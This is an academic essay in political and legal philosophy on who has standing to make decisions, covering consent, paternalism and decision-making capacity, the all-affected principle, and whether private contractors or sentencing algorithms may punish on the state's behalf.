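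Defenders of the conferral view can stop the regress at a person whose standing needs no grant. A patient can consent to an operation because the body is hers, and nobody had to give her that power. In politics, Adamo traces a similar answer to Rousseau, for whom the people hold political power and delegate its exercise to a government. Defenders can also stop the regress at a shared practice. The procedure for naming ships works because people accept it, even though nobody authorised them to do so.

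These answers stop the regress, but if any of them is right, not all standing is conferred. They are compatible with a narrower claim, that standing over other people's bodies, property or affairs has to come from those people or from someone with standing over them. This claim still explains why Williams needed Mohr's consent, but it doesn't explain why Mohr had standing to make decisions about her own body.

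### Parents and rescuers

Parents are a problem even for the narrower claim. Nobody appointed Tommie Granville as her daughters' mother, and the girls never asked her to make decisions for them. Yet parents can permit a doctor to treat their own young children, and Manson points out that they can't do this for anybody else's.

It is more natural to say that the law recognises and regulates parents' standing than that the law gives it to them. A defender might plausibly reply that the law gives standing to adoptive parents, since a court chooses them. That reply is less plausible for Granville, whose decisions the Washington Supreme Court protected against the state's own statute. The defender could appeal to the Constitution instead, but parents made decisions for their children long before there was one.

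The surgeon who treats an unconscious stranger has no grant either. Defenders of informed consent often say that he has the patient's "presumed consent". Critics call this a fiction, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the phrase might mean only that the patient would have agreed if able to decide. If nobody knows the patient's views, the only evidence for this may be that most people would agree.

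This reading makes sense of how refusals work. If the surgeon finds a card in the patient's pocket refusing blood transfusions, he shouldn't give her one, even if she needs it as much as any other patient. So her will matters. But if there is no card, she has not given him permission, even if he can predict that she would have. It seems better to say that he may act because she needs help and nobody can ask her, unless he has reason to think she would refuse.

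Adamo takes a similar step in politics, arguing that citizens have a duty to delegate the planning of social life to a state if it makes adequate plans to solve society's problems and publicly explains what they are for. On this view, citizens who never delegate must still obey the state's plans. But a duty to delegate isn't the same as delegating. If you ought to lend your neighbour your car and you refuse, he still can't take it. Adamo also argues that people who don't delegate must obey because their disobedience could harm those who do. That may be a good reason to obey the law, but it depends on the effects of disobedience, not on a grant of authority.

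### Grants from the wrong person

On the conferral view, people can't confer standing they don't have. Manson imagines two joint owners of an item, either of whom may sell it. One sells it without telling the other, who then lets a friend use it. The friend seems to have permission, but the consent has no effect because the item now belongs to someone else. Manson compares such consent to a forged theatre ticket, which is for a particular show but doesn't entitle anyone to see it. The friend may be blameless, but he has no standing to use the item.

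This verdict is harder to accept when many people have relied on the grant. Suppose a committee appoints a registrar without a quorum, and she marries hundreds of couples before anyone notices. On a strict version of the view, none of the couples is married, just as Austin's purser can't conduct a wedding in place of the captain. Many legal systems would still uphold the marriages.

A defender can treat these weddings as the law treats the branch manager's contract. The public body that put the registrar in office gave the couples good reason to think she could marry them. Upholding their marriages protects them without making her appointment valid. Once she learns of the mistake, she should stop conducting weddings until the committee appoints her with enough members present.

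## The view that standing belongs to those with a stake

The conferral view does not explain why Mohr had standing over her own ears. A natural answer is that the ears were hers and she would have to live with the result of any operation. This answer combines the idea that a matter belongs to the person whose life, body or property it is with the idea that everyone whose interests a decision affects should share in making it. Both ideas favour Mohr over Williams, but they conflict when a decision about one person's life matters a great deal to somebody else.

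### Personal sovereignty

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg used the term *personal sovereignty* for the control adults have over their own lives, by analogy with a state's control over its territory. A country may not annex a neighbor's badly run province just because it would govern the province better, and your friends may not take over your bank account just because they are better with money.

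Kong (2015), in *The Space Between Second-Personal Respect and Rational Care*, describes a husband who takes up increasingly extreme sports. His wife resents the time and money he spends on them and fears for his life. She can demand that he stop, but she can't force him to, as she could if he were their 15-year-old son. Her stake in his survival is large, and might even exceed his own if he had stopped caring whether he lived. Personal sovereignty therefore belongs to the person whose life it is, even when someone else has more to gain or lose.

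Overriding such a choice is *paternalism*. *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?* (den Hartogh, 2015) describes the standard case as one in which someone acts against a person's wishes to protect her well-being. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin understands paternalism more broadly, as taking over another person's judgement within that person's own domain. Suppose you have written a speech for your sister's wedding, and a friend secretly rewrites it because he thinks his jokes will please the guests more. He isn't trying to protect you, but he has replaced your judgement with his own. Shiffrin's account explains your annoyance, but it can't explain why the speech was yours to write, because it assumes that the speech falls within your domain.

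Philosophers call paternalism *hard* if the person is fit to make the decision and *soft* if she isn't. The usual example of soft paternalism comes from John Stuart Mill, who imagined stopping a man from stepping onto a bridge that is about to collapse. Feinberg thought this was not really paternalism, because the man doesn't know about the danger and doesn't want to risk his life. Den Hartogh replies that this reasoning doesn't fit many cases of soft paternalism. Carers may be right to stop a woman with dementia from cooking or spending her own money, but they can't claim to be doing what she wants, because she won't thank them once they explain.

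### A vote for everyone affected

People want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives. *The All Affected Interests Principle* (Warren, 2017) treats this as a basic intuition about what democracy is good for. The *all-affected principle* turns the intuition into a rule that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Its main rival, the *all-subjected principle*, gives a say only to people the decision binds. If a country dumps its surplus wheat abroad, foreign farmers lose income, but the policy doesn't order them to do anything. They would therefore have a say in the policy under the all-affected principle but not under the all-subjected principle.

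In *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, Goodin argues that the all-subjected principle does not leave each country's elections to its own residents. States have long claimed a right to prosecute anyone who counterfeits their currency, wherever the counterfeiter is, and they now often claim the same right over terrorism. These laws bind foreigners who have never left home. A counterfeiting law makes no difference to a foreigner who never forges banknotes, but it makes no difference to most citizens either, and they are still subject to it.

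Goodin thinks territorial electorates once made sense because people had their most frequent, certain and wide-ranging dealings with those who lived nearby. States now regularly affect and bind people far away, so he proposes an additional tier of government in which those people would vote. Local voters would still decide local matters.

Since some people have more at stake than others, perhaps some votes should count for more. Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy*, thinks proportional influence fits best if democracy is a way of adding up interests. Goodin defends one vote each on the ground that stakes may balance out over many issues. Suppose each fisherman has a stake of 9 in the harbour and 1 in the school, and each parent has the reverse. Everyone then has a total stake of 10 in a council that runs both. If a separate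 board ran the harbour, the fishermen would have a case for votes that count for more, but somebody would have to measure the stakes, and people asked how much they cared would have a reason to exaggerate.

### The rejected suitors

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) imagines four men who propose to the same woman. Her decision matters greatly to all of them, but nobody would suggest that the five should vote on whom she marries. The men could outvote her four to one. Weighting the votes by stake wouldn't guarantee her the choice, because a man desperately in love might have more at stake than a woman who was nearly indifferent.

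Nozick adds the case of the conductor Arturo Toscanini, whose orchestra depended on him commercially. If he retired, most of the musicians would probably have to take much less desirable jobs, but Nozick thinks this gave them no right to a say in the decision. In another example, you lend your bus to a group of people for a year, and their stake in it grows as they come to rely on it. Nozick thinks the decision to take it back is still yours when you return.

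Goodin can agree that the suitors have no say in the marriage. He applies the all-affected principle only to matters that people should settle by voting, and he accepts that there is a private sphere that majorities may not enter, though he takes no position on how to mark it out. The example is therefore no objection to his theory of elections, but it does show that having a stake isn't enough for standing. We first have to know whether a decision already belongs to somebody, and we can't learn that by adding up the stakes.

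Nozick goes further. He excludes decisions that somebody has a right to make and acts that violate people's rights, such as theft and assault, and doubts that anything significant is left for the affected to share. The climate is a plausible counterexample. *The All-Affected Principle* describes Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire cools the earth by firing sulphur into the atmosphere from Texas, helping some people and harming others. Nobody owns the climate, so it is hard to see whose decision this could be. Nozick might say that the billionaire violates the losers' rights. But if everyone who would lose from cooling could forbid it, and everyone who would lose from warming could forbid the emissions that cause it, almost anyone could veto almost anything. A joint decision seems better than either that or leaving the matter to the billionaire.

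The bus example is also less convincing than the marriage example. Your right to the bus depends on rules of property, and other people can have a say in those rules even if they have none in what you do with the bus. Nozick uses the same example against rent control, but tenants might have a say in tenancy law without having one in whether their landlord sells. It is much harder to believe that the woman's right to choose her husband depends on rules the suitors could vote to change.

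### A share, a hearing or consideration

A stake in a decision might entitle someone to share in making it, to be heard before somebody else makes it, or only to have her interests considered. In Hohfeld's terms, someone who shares in making the decision shares a power. The rights to be heard and to have one's interests considered are claims against the person who decides, and they leave the decision with that person.

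The suitors have at most a claim to consideration. Nozick allows that people with the right to decide may still have to consider the effects on others, so the woman might owe the men a prompt and kind answer, but she doesn't have to listen to their arguments. Neighbours who object to a homeowner's extension often get a hearing, because a planning officer must read their objections. The officer holds her power for the benefit of people in the area, whereas the woman doesn't hold her life for the benefit of her suitors. A court that asks whether an applicant has a "sufficient interest" is also deciding whether to hear him, not whether to give him a vote on the judgement.

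What people can claim because they have a stake in a decision seems to depend on whose decision it is. If it belongs to a private person, those affected can usually ask only for consideration. If it belongs to an official who acts on their behalf, they can often ask for a hearing. They have the best case for a share in making the decision when it doesn't already belong to anyone, as with decisions about the climate.

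### Who votes on who votes?

Even if everyone affected by a decision should share in making it, somebody has to identify those people, and who is affected depends on the outcome. Suppose a town of 100 voters must choose between a dam and a bridge. The dam would dry up the river that a village of 30 voters relies on, while the bridge would not affect the village. In the town, 55 voters want the dam and 45 want the bridge, and all 30 village voters would choose the bridge.

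| Who votes | Votes for the dam | Votes for the bridge | Does the result affect the village? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The town alone | 55 | 45 | Yes, so the village should have voted |
| The town and the village | 55 | 75 | No, so the village should not have voted |

If only the people the decision actually affects may vote, neither electorate is the right one. Another vote to settle the electorate doesn't help, since somebody must first decide who votes in that one. The political theorist Frederick Whelan, whom Goodin quotes, concludes that even the most democratic community depends on earlier, "inescapably undemocratic decisions" about who belongs to it.

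In a 2007 paper, Goodin tried to break the circle by counting everyone a possible decision might affect. The village then gets a vote because the dam is an option, even if the bridge is chosen. But a government could do almost anything, so this reading gives nearly everyone a vote on nearly everything. It is consistent, but we can no longer use it to separate one electorate from another.

*Defining the demos* focuses on what a group may do instead of whom its decisions affect. A group may run its own affairs if it doesn't injure others, much as individuals may run their own lives. The town could then vote without the village, but it couldn't dry up the village's river. This approach works well for the dam but less well for the climate, where any available policy may injure somebody.

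The same paper argues that only agents can take part in democratic decisions, and that some beings with interests aren't agents. A newborn baby, for example, has a large stake in next year's health budget, but she can't vote on it or even make decisions about her own life.

### Decision-making capacity

Medicine has developed the most detailed account of when people can decide for themselves. The law in many Western countries presumes that adults can, but allows doctors or courts to find that a patient lacks *decision-making capacity*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* lists the four abilities that accounts of this capacity usually include. Suppose a man has a badly infected foot and his doctors recommend amputation.

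- **Understanding**: he can take in the basic facts, such as that the infection may spread and kill him.
- **Appreciation**: he can see that these facts apply to him. A man who repeats them correctly but insists that his own foot is healthy may fail here.
- **Reasoning**: he can compare the options and their consequences, such as living without a foot and risking death.
- **Choice**: he can communicate a decision. Some stroke patients can't do this even by blinking, though their minds are active.

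Assessors apply these tests to a particular decision. Someone may be able to decide about her diet but not her investments, so a general test, such as counting down from 100 in sevens, isn't enough. According to Kong, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 in England and Wales uses a test specific to the time and the issue.

All four abilities come in degrees, but the question of whether the decision is the patient's needs a yes-or-no answer. Most accounts therefore set a *threshold*. A patient who barely passes it has as much standing over his own foot as a professor of surgery has over hers. If the decision went instead to whoever was best at making it, it would often go to the doctor.

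A patient can also pass and then make a choice that others find irrational, such as refusing a life-saving blood transfusion for religious reasons. Refusing medical advice doesn't by itself show a lack of capacity. But a test of the four abilities may miss values that come from an illness. The psychiatrist Jacinta Tan and her colleagues gave a standard test of capacity to patients with anorexia. Some who passed gave reasons for refusing treatment that reflected an extreme concern with being fat, which Tan attributes to the illness. Assessors have to ask about values to notice this, but they also need a way to distinguish values that come from an illness from values that are merely unusual, or the religious patient may also lose the right to decide.

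### Should the threshold rise with the risk?

Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argue that the more a decision could harm a patient, the more capable the patient must be of making it. Bromwich and Millum (2026), in *The Separate Grounds of Competence*, test this idea on Medhi, an imaginary man with moderate dementia. He has given blood for years and wants to continue, although he can't remember the difference between giving blood and giving plasma. He could also join an early trial of a leukaemia drug, which he wrongly believes will cure him. It seems right to let him give blood but not to let him decide about the trial alone, and requiring more ability for riskier decisions gives both results.

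Bromwich and Millum object that risk is different from difficulty. A juggler who can manage three balls but not four fails because four are harder to juggle, not because they are more dangerous. They describe a woman with mild cognitive impairment and acute appendicitis. She understands that surgery will probably save her life, and she wants it. Her doctors also offer an extra X-ray, but she can't follow the trade-off between a small chance of correcting the diagnosis and the cost and tiny cancer risk. If the threshold depends on risk, she might be fit to decide about the X-ray but not about the surgery, which is more dangerous, even though the surgery is the decision she understands.

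The philosopher Mark Wicclair raises another problem. Accepting the surgery is safe and refusing it is dangerous, so a patient might have enough ability to accept but not to refuse. It would then be odd to call the decision hers. Den Hartogh agrees that a patient can't have standing to give only one of two answers, but he thinks the risk can still affect whether she has standing to choose between them. If she doesn't, her agreement doesn't count either, and somebody else must consent for her.

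Part of this dispute concerns evidence instead of ability, since Buchanan and Brock also want greater certainty that the patient meets the standard when the harm would be greater. Suppose the threshold of ability is fixed, and an assessor thinks there is a probability *p* that a patient is above it. Let *W* be the wrong done by overriding a capable patient and *H* the harm of letting an incapable one go ahead. Overriding her then has an expected cost of *pW*, and letting her decide has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*H*. It is better to let her decide if

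*p* > *H* / (*H* + *W*)

If *H* equals *W*, the assessor needs to be more than 50 per cent sure that the patient has capacity, and if *H* is nine times *W*, more than 90 per cent sure. Higher risk can therefore justify a more careful examination without changing how much ability the patient needs. This explains why doctors look more closely at a dangerous refusal than at a safe acceptance. If *p* is 1, the patient keeps the decision however large *H* is, because the formula counts the harm only if she lacks capacity.

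Den Hartogh would reject that last step. He thinks doctors who vary the threshold are really weighing a patient's abilities against other things, including the harm, her own values and the insult of overriding her. He would have them do so openly, with no threshold and no sharp line between hard and soft paternalism. This is more candid than finding a patient incapable because one dislikes her choice. But even a fully capable patient could then lose the decision if the harm was large enough, so her standing would no longer settle whether the decision was hers.

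Bromwich and Millum instead separate two things that capacity is supposed to give a patient, the power to consent and a claim that others not interfere with her choices for her own good. They think the power to consent requires only the capacity to value things, meaning to see them as worthwhile and treat them as reasons for action, while the claim against interference requires the greater ability to be responsible for her choices. Medhi can value helping others, so a nurse who takes his blood has his permission. He could also consent to the trial, but those who care for him could step in because he can't take responsibility for the risk.

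Bromwich and Millum apply the same distinction to Donna Rayhons, who had severe dementia and lived in a nursing home in Iowa. The home advised her husband, Henry, against sex with her. Prosecutors later charged him with sexual abuse, but they couldn't prove that any sexual activity had taken place, so a court acquitted him. Bromwich and Millum think Donna may still have been able to consent, because press reports described her steady affection for him. But they think her carers might have had to intervene if sex had left her distressed. Under a single threshold, she would have both protections or neither.

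A patient who loses the right to make a decision may still have a claim to be heard and considered. The Mental Capacity Act encourages people without capacity to take part in decisions about their best interests, and requires those who decide for them to consider their feelings, beliefs and values. Kong argues that people without capacity are owed respect as well as care, so asking what they want is a way to respect them and not only to find out what would be good for them.

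### The patient and the better-informed doctor

Suppose a patient with full capacity refuses an operation that her surgeon is sure she needs. The decision is hers, even though he knows more about medicine. Patients often know more than their surgeons about what matters to them, but that can't be the whole reason the decision is hers. It would still be hers if the surgeon were her brother and knew her well enough to predict that she would regret refusing.

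The fact that deciding for herself is good for a person is not enough to give her standing to decide. As Bromwich and Millum point out, a careful paternalist will already have counted that benefit, and will interfere whenever the harm of letting her decide outweighs it. Raz's independence condition similarly leaves room for interference wherever deciding well matters more than deciding for oneself.

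Bromwich and Millum's own answer is that a capable adult can take responsibility for what happens to her. If she knows the danger and refuses help, others should normally not count the harm to her as a reason to interfere. This explains why the surgeon's expertise doesn't entitle him to decide for her. He knows better than she does how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, but once she has accepted the risk, that harm is no longer a reason for him to override her. Bromwich and Millum allow exceptions where a minor interference would prevent a very grave harm.

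Den Hartogh observes that a patient doesn't need standing to have her choice respected when everybody agrees with it. Standing matters when others think she is wrong, as the surgeon does here. He can still argue with her, and he must tell her what he knows, because she can't accept a risk that nobody has explained.

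## The view that some acts need a particular kind of agent

A man breaks a shop window, and a court fines him £500. If a neighbour had taken £500 from the man's house because the man deserved to lose it, that would have been theft, even if the neighbour had sent the money to the treasury. One explanation is that nobody gave the neighbour permission. Some legal philosophers go further and argue that he couldn't have punished the man at all, because only the state can punish. Punishing would then be like naming a ship. In J. L. Austin's example, an impostor smashes the bottle and announces a name, but the ship isn't named because he wasn't the person appointed to name it. However, the neighbour's act leaves the man £500 poorer whether or not it counts as punishment, whereas the impostor only broke a bottle.

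We call it a fine when the court takes the money and a theft when the neighbour does because we already believe that only the court was entitled to it. The labels alone are therefore not evidence for the view. Its defenders have to explain why the agent matters, and why a carefully chosen private substitute would not be adequate.

### Acting on a private judgement

Harel (2008) observes in *Why Only the State May Inflict Criminal Sanctions* that if the state has the job of punishing only because it is more likely than anyone else to work out what wrongdoers deserve, private people could in principle replace it. Reformers have proposed private prisons, private probation services and penalties that shame offenders in public.

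Harel objects that someone who inflicts a sanction privately acts on her own judgement, not the state's, about the right response to a crime. Suppose a judge orders a shoplifter to stand outside the shop with a sign saying what he did. How much he suffers depends on whether passers-by sneer, shrug or stop to commiserate. The state has forbidden the theft but left strangers to judge what it deserves. Harel thinks the state must not approve or encourage this, because doing so gives private judgement too much weight.

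He accepts that a radical change in the state or in other agents might make private sanctions just, but he thinks lower costs or better private judgement would not be enough. He imagines a community that transfers the power to punish children from their parents to the nearest neighbours because it thinks loving parents are too soft. He suspects that many people would find this preposterous because they think the power belongs to the parents, and not merely because they doubt that neighbours would judge better. German law makes a comparable distinction between public and private sanctions. Its criminal code requires courts to deduct a sanction that a court has already imposed for the same offence, but does not require them to deduct what private people have done to the offender.

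Harel's argument works best against shaming, where the public decides how much the sanction hurts. It is weaker against private prisons, because if a court has set a three-year term and a company's guards only keep the doors locked, the guards don't need an opinion about the crime.

### Conforming to an order

Dorfman and Harel's argument in *The Case Against Privatization* (2012) also covers the guards. They hold that a private person can conform to the state's order without executing it. Suppose a town council orders the felling of a diseased tree, and a man who hates the tree cuts it down that night without having heard of the order. He has done what the council wanted, but he hasn't carried out its decision, and nobody would say that the council felled the tree. Dorfman and Harel think a private prison company is in a similar position. They argue that its treatment of prisoners is not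 an act of the state, so it can't achieve the purpose that justifies the use of force, which in punishment is to condemn the crime. Similarly, they argue that mercenaries' fighting can't count as fighting for the public good.

But a company that fells the tree because the council hired it does seem to carry out the order. Dorfman and Harel therefore need another way to distinguish a contractor from an official. According to Taylor (2023), in *Justice by Algorithm*, they argue that officials defer to a public point of view. Officials stay open to political guidance and intervention, and work within institutions that establish what that point of view is. A contractor may owe the state only what the contract specifies.

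### Israel's private prison

In 2004 the Israeli parliament passed an Act allowing a company to run one prison for 800 inmates. Medina describes its terms in *Constitutional Limits to Privatization*. The company's guards could search inmates, restrain them with reasonable force and use weapons to stop an escape, and its director could isolate an inmate for up to 48 hours. Only the state could hold disciplinary hearings or extend the isolation. The staff had the same public-law duties as state guards, and public supervisors could revoke the company's licence. The government expected the arrangement to improve inmates' living conditions and save about 350 million shekels over 25 years.

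The Supreme Court struck down the Act in November 2009, by eight votes to one. Two justices in the majority thought that the culture of a profit-making company created an unavoidable risk of unjustified force. Medina points out that they relied on assumptions about private prisons, not on evidence. All eight agreed on another ground, that inmates' rights to liberty and human dignity include a right not to be under the coercive power of a private company's employees, however those employees behave. Volokh (2012), in *Privatization and the Elusive Employee-Contractor Distinction*, quotes a passage in which the Court assumed that the length of imprisonment and the actual violation of rights would be identical in public and private prisons.

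Medina thinks the result was right but the reasoning was wrong. He would have relied on a constitutional rule against privatising "core" governmental powers. The two approaches differ on whether an inmate's consent could matter. If the inmate has a claim that only the state may hold him, perhaps he can waive it in return for a better cell. His preference makes no difference if parliament has no power to hand over a prison.

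Both approaches also have to explain why prisons are special. Israel already let private hospitals detain mental patients by force and private lawyers prosecute on the state's behalf, and the Court had approved most such arrangements. Coercion can't be the whole explanation, since the private hospitals use it too.

### Employees are hired too

Volokh grants, for the sake of argument, that only the state should punish. But the state is a network of relationships, so individual people have to carry out its punishments, and in a liberal society everyone starts out as a private person. Governments mostly get people to work for them by paying them. We call some of these deals employment and others contracting out, but in both a private individual does the state's work for money, with purposes of her own and some room to pursue them.

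Volokh thinks the choice between employees and contractors can still matter a great deal, because a company paid a flat daily fee per prisoner has different incentives from a salaried guard. He treats this as an empirical question. If the choice didn't affect anyone's behavior and nobody minded it, he would see no grounds for objection.

Volokh is right that being on the payroll doesn't turn a private person into the state. Dorfman and Harel can answer that officials differ from contractors in how far politicians can guide and redirect them, not in whether they are paid. This answer keeps the distinction between executing an order and merely conforming to it, but it moves the boundary between public and private. A company whose staff took political direction as readily as civil servants would then be public in the sense that matters, and a police force that nobody could control would not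 be. Volokh's reply also doesn't help the neighbour with the £500, because nobody hired him.

### Judge Judy and Judge Joe

Some American courts use a program called COMPAS, which rates a defendant's risk of reoffending on a ten-point scale from the answers to 137 questions. Critics have accused it of inaccuracy and racial bias. Taylor sets these complaints aside by imagining a program that chooses sentences as well as a competent judge. Taylor compares Judge Judy, who weighs every case herself, with Judge Joe, who always does what the program recommends. Taylor thinks Joe's sentences lack something, even though they are as good as Judy's.

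When Judy gives one burglar four years and another two, she expresses the view that the first did something worse. She also shows the victims that their community takes their rights seriously. Joe's sentences don't condemn anyone. He relies on a program and hasn't weighed anything himself, so the difference between his sentences doesn't express a view of his. He can answer for his decision to rely on the program, but not for each sentence that follows. For example, if the program had a hidden racial bias that he didn't share, its sentences wouldn't reflect his values. In Austin's terms, Joe's sentences are hollow. They aren't void, because he holds the office and the prison will admit the burglar on his order.

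Taylor requires *meaningful public control* of sentencing, which means that people with standing to act for the political community must keep moral responsibility for every sentencing decision. They may be judges, or officials who design a sentencing program. They may even work for a private company, if democratic bodies control the design closely enough. Taylor requires standing because responsibility alone isn't enough. In the debate about autonomous weapons, many people think that designers and regulators can share responsibility for what a weapon does, and the designers of a sentencing program might likewise be responsible for its sentences. But a private programmer can't condemn a burglar on behalf of a community, however sincerely she disapproves of him. Machine learning makes meaningful public control harder to achieve, because no programmer writes the rules that the program ends up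 following.

Critics doubt that sentencing needs to condemn anyone, because the guilty verdict may already do so, and the punishment may too. Even if something is lost when Joe passes sentence, quicker and more consistent courts might be worth the loss.

They also doubt that anything is lost. Joe can tell the burglar in open court that what he did was wrong and that he will go to prison for it. Judges often feel little about petty thefts, or feel sorry for the thief, and they sometimes have to impose mandatory sentences they disagree with. It would be strange to say that none of these sentences expresses condemnation. Similarly, if a president apologises to a minority for past injustices and has an algorithm work out the compensation, it is hard to believe that using the algorithm would spoil the apology.

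Taylor has a good answer about mandatory sentences, because they were chosen by a legislature, which can act for the community. The apology is a harder case, but an apology is separate from a payment, whereas the length of a sentence should show how wrong the crime was. A closer comparison would be a president who let the algorithm decide which injustices deserved an apology. So Joe can probably condemn burglary, but if nobody who acts for the public can explain why one burglar got four years and another got two, the extra two years don't express anybody's judgement.

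### The case for automated sentencing

Thomsen (2020), in *Iudicium ex Machinae*, defends sentencing programs whose output would normally be the sentence itself. He argues that we have a moral reason to use whichever method comes closest to just sentences, and he thinks a well-designed program would come closer than human judges, who are bad at weighing many factors at once. So, all else equal, we ought to use the program. The gain in consistency could be large. Tasioulas, in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, cites a study of American asylum cases in which one judge admitted 5 per cent of applicants and another 88 per cent, although the cases were allocated at random.

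Thomsen wants people to write the program's rules instead of training it on past cases. He argues that a program can learn to predict rain from records of when it rained, but can't learn just sentencing from records of the sentences judges gave, because courts punish too harshly. A human judge would still have to tell the program some things, such as whether there were mitigating circumstances. Thomsen also considers the common complaints that algorithms invade privacy, are opaque and can be biased. He replies that this kind of program need not be worse than a good judge in any of these ways, because it would use the same information and the same theory of just sentencing.

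Philosophers disagree about which theory of just sentencing is true, so Thomsen suggests combining several. Suppose we think three theories have a 45, 30 and 25 per cent chance of being true, and they recommend 30, 180 and 135 days in prison. The weighted average is

0.45 × 30 + 0.30 × 180 + 0.25 × 135 ≈ 101 days

This calculation treats a day too much punishment as no worse than a day too little. Many theories hold that punishing too much is worse, and Thomsen would adjust it to allow for this.

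Someone objecting from standing would challenge the words "all else equal". Taylor could still accept much of the proposal, since officials could write and publish the rules. But somebody has to choose the 45, 30 and 25 per cent, and so decide how severely the community condemns each crime. Experts in ethics might choose best, but under Taylor's principle they would need to act for the public and stay under its control.

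Thomsen also sees the greatest danger in public control. He thinks that politicians in many countries win support by appealing to uninformed demands for harsher punishment, and that judges use their discretion to soften the results. If those politicians oversaw the program, it would be harsh and no judge could soften it. Thomsen concludes that automated sentencing is desirable in theory but that perhaps we ought not to try it. The people with standing to set sentences may therefore be worse at it than people without standing.

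### Answering to reasons

The legal scholar Eugene Volokh would assess artificial judges by their output. Tasioulas reports that Volokh would accept a program as a judge if its written judgements persuaded a panel of expert lawyers as well as those of human judges did.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that this isn't enough, even if the program is always right. He imagines a Martian who can predict, word for word, what any human judge would write, by calculating the movements of particles. The Martian takes over a court and orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings. When Tom asks why, the Martian can only reply that, given how the particles were arranged, a human judge would have printed this order. That explains the order but offers no justification for it, and Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks Tom could laugh and leave. He argues that a program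 trained on data has the same problem, because it reaches its decisions through correlations, and any reasons it prints, however good, aren't the basis of those decisions.

He sets a low standard for human judges. A judge who says only that a rule requires Tom to pay has given the right kind of answer, even if the rule is a bad one. Tasioulas similarly distinguishes a decision that merely conforms to the law from one that complies with it by using it as a guide. He thinks the rule of law matters mainly because it respects people's ability to weigh reasons and choose for themselves. He asks whether a judge must have that ability in order to respect it fully in others.

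Ebrahimi Afrouzi admits that juries are a problem for his view, since they don't explain their verdicts, but he suggests that each juror may still have reasons for her vote. Another objection is that human reasoning depends on brain cells, which don't follow reasons either. He replies, less convincingly, that reasoning takes place at a higher level than the cells. Someone could say the same about a program, so he needs to show why correlations can't support reasoning if brain cells can. His argument also doesn't clearly apply to Thomsen's program, which would follow rules written by people.

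Even if the argument succeeds, it concerns competence more than standing. Deciding for reasons is part of a judge's task, and the Martian can't do it. A machine that could reason about the law would still have no standing to decide cases until someone entitled to appoint judges appointed it. But competence could be a condition of appointment, just as a parent keeps the right to make decisions about her children only if she is fit.

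The claim that judges must belong to the community they judge would be a claim about standing. Ebrahimi Afrouzi discusses a related view, which he attributes to Ian Kerr and Carissima Mathen, that the capacity to judge depends on membership. He replies that colonial judges weren't members of the communities they judged. The example shows that outsiders are able to judge, but not that colonial judges had standing to do so, and the people they judged had good reason to deny that they had it.

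### Without condemnation

Taylor takes the idea of punishment as condemnation mainly from Joel Feinberg, who thought punishment differs from a penalty, such as a parking fine, because it expresses resentment and disapproval. If the whole process, including the sentence, is instead meant only to prevent crime, then a prison term succeeds if it deters people or keeps them off the streets, no matter who chose its length or who guards the prisoners. In that case, Dorfman and Harel's argument about prisons fails, though their argument about mercenaries does not, and Taylor's complaint about Joe fails too.

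Taylor says he doesn't need Feinberg's theory, and he is right in one respect, because someone can justify prison by its effect on crime and still value the condemnation a judge expresses in passing sentence. But if that condemnation has no value, or the verdict already expresses enough of it, Taylor has no reason left to prefer Judy.

Punishing and condemning can also require different standing. Taylor cites the philosopher Tommie Shelby, who argues that a state may lack the standing to condemn crimes in which it is complicit. Shelby suggests that such a state should use punishment only to contain violent crime, without claiming the moral high ground. If he is right, a state's standing to imprison people doesn't depend on its standing to condemn them.

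The other arguments rely less on condemnation. Harel needs the premise that the state, having forbidden something, should judge what breaking the prohibition deserves, although someone who cared only about deterrence might be glad to let strangers' scorn deter people instead. The Israeli majority appealed to liberty and dignity, and Tom's ten shillings may be an ordinary debt, with nobody to condemn. These arguments support requiring that people who coerce others for the state act on public decisions, and that somebody be able to give reasons for what they do. This requirement limits how the state may delegate, but it doesn't show that the agent must be of a particular kind, because a closely supervised contractor could meet it, and perhaps a program could too. The neighbour who took the £500 doesn't meet it, but a simpler objection is that nobody authorised him.

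The stronger claim, that nobody else can do the act, is most convincing for acts that convey someone's own attitude. If a stranger apologises to your sister for something you did, without telling you, you still haven't apologised. A community's condemnation of a crime may be another such act. A parking fine doesn't convey an attitude in this way, so the view gives no reason to prefer that a traffic warden issue it rather than a camera.

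## Whether better judgement can ever be enough

A man fishes alone from a small boat and decides each morning whether the weather is safe enough to go out. He gets this right 80 per cent of the time, and his neighbour, a retired coastguard officer, would get it right 95 per cent of the time. If the fisherman always followed the neighbour's advice, he would make 50 mistakes over 1,000 mornings instead of 200, and the decision would still be his. If he prefers to rely on his own judgement, the rival views of standing differ on whether the neighbour's better record could ever entitle the neighbour to lock up the boat.

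### The price of a decision

One way to answer is to weigh the mistakes against the value of deciding for oneself. Let every mistake cost *c*, whether the fisherman stays ashore on a fine day or goes out on a dangerous one, and let *v* be the value to him of making one morning's decision himself. His mistakes cost 0.20*c* a morning on average, and the neighbour's would cost 0.05*c*. Weighing therefore favours the neighbour when

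0.15*c* > *v*, that is, when *c* > *v* / 0.15 ≈ 6.7*v*

The fisherman decides on a sheltered lake, where a mistake might do harm equal to twice *v*, but the neighbour decides on a rocky coast, where the harm might be twenty times *v*. This is so even though neither man is any wiser on the coast and neither has agreed to anything. On this reckoning, high enough stakes always outweigh the fisherman's standing, but greater accuracy doesn't always do so. Even a neighbour who was never wrong would prevent only 0.20*c* of harm a morning, so he would still need *c* to be more than 5*v*.

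The fisherman loses less if the neighbour steps in only when the two men disagree. If their errors are independent, the neighbour is right and the fisherman wrong on 190 mornings in 1,000, and the reverse is true on 40. Overruling the fisherman on those 230 mornings still leaves 150 fewer mistakes. If he loses *v* only when he is overruled, weighing favours letting the neighbour overrule him once 150*c* exceeds 230*v*, which happens when *c* is about 1.5 times *v*. The fisherman could reply that a man who may go out only while his neighbour agrees isn't really deciding on any morning. Then he loses *v* every day, and the threshold goes back to 6.7 times *v*.

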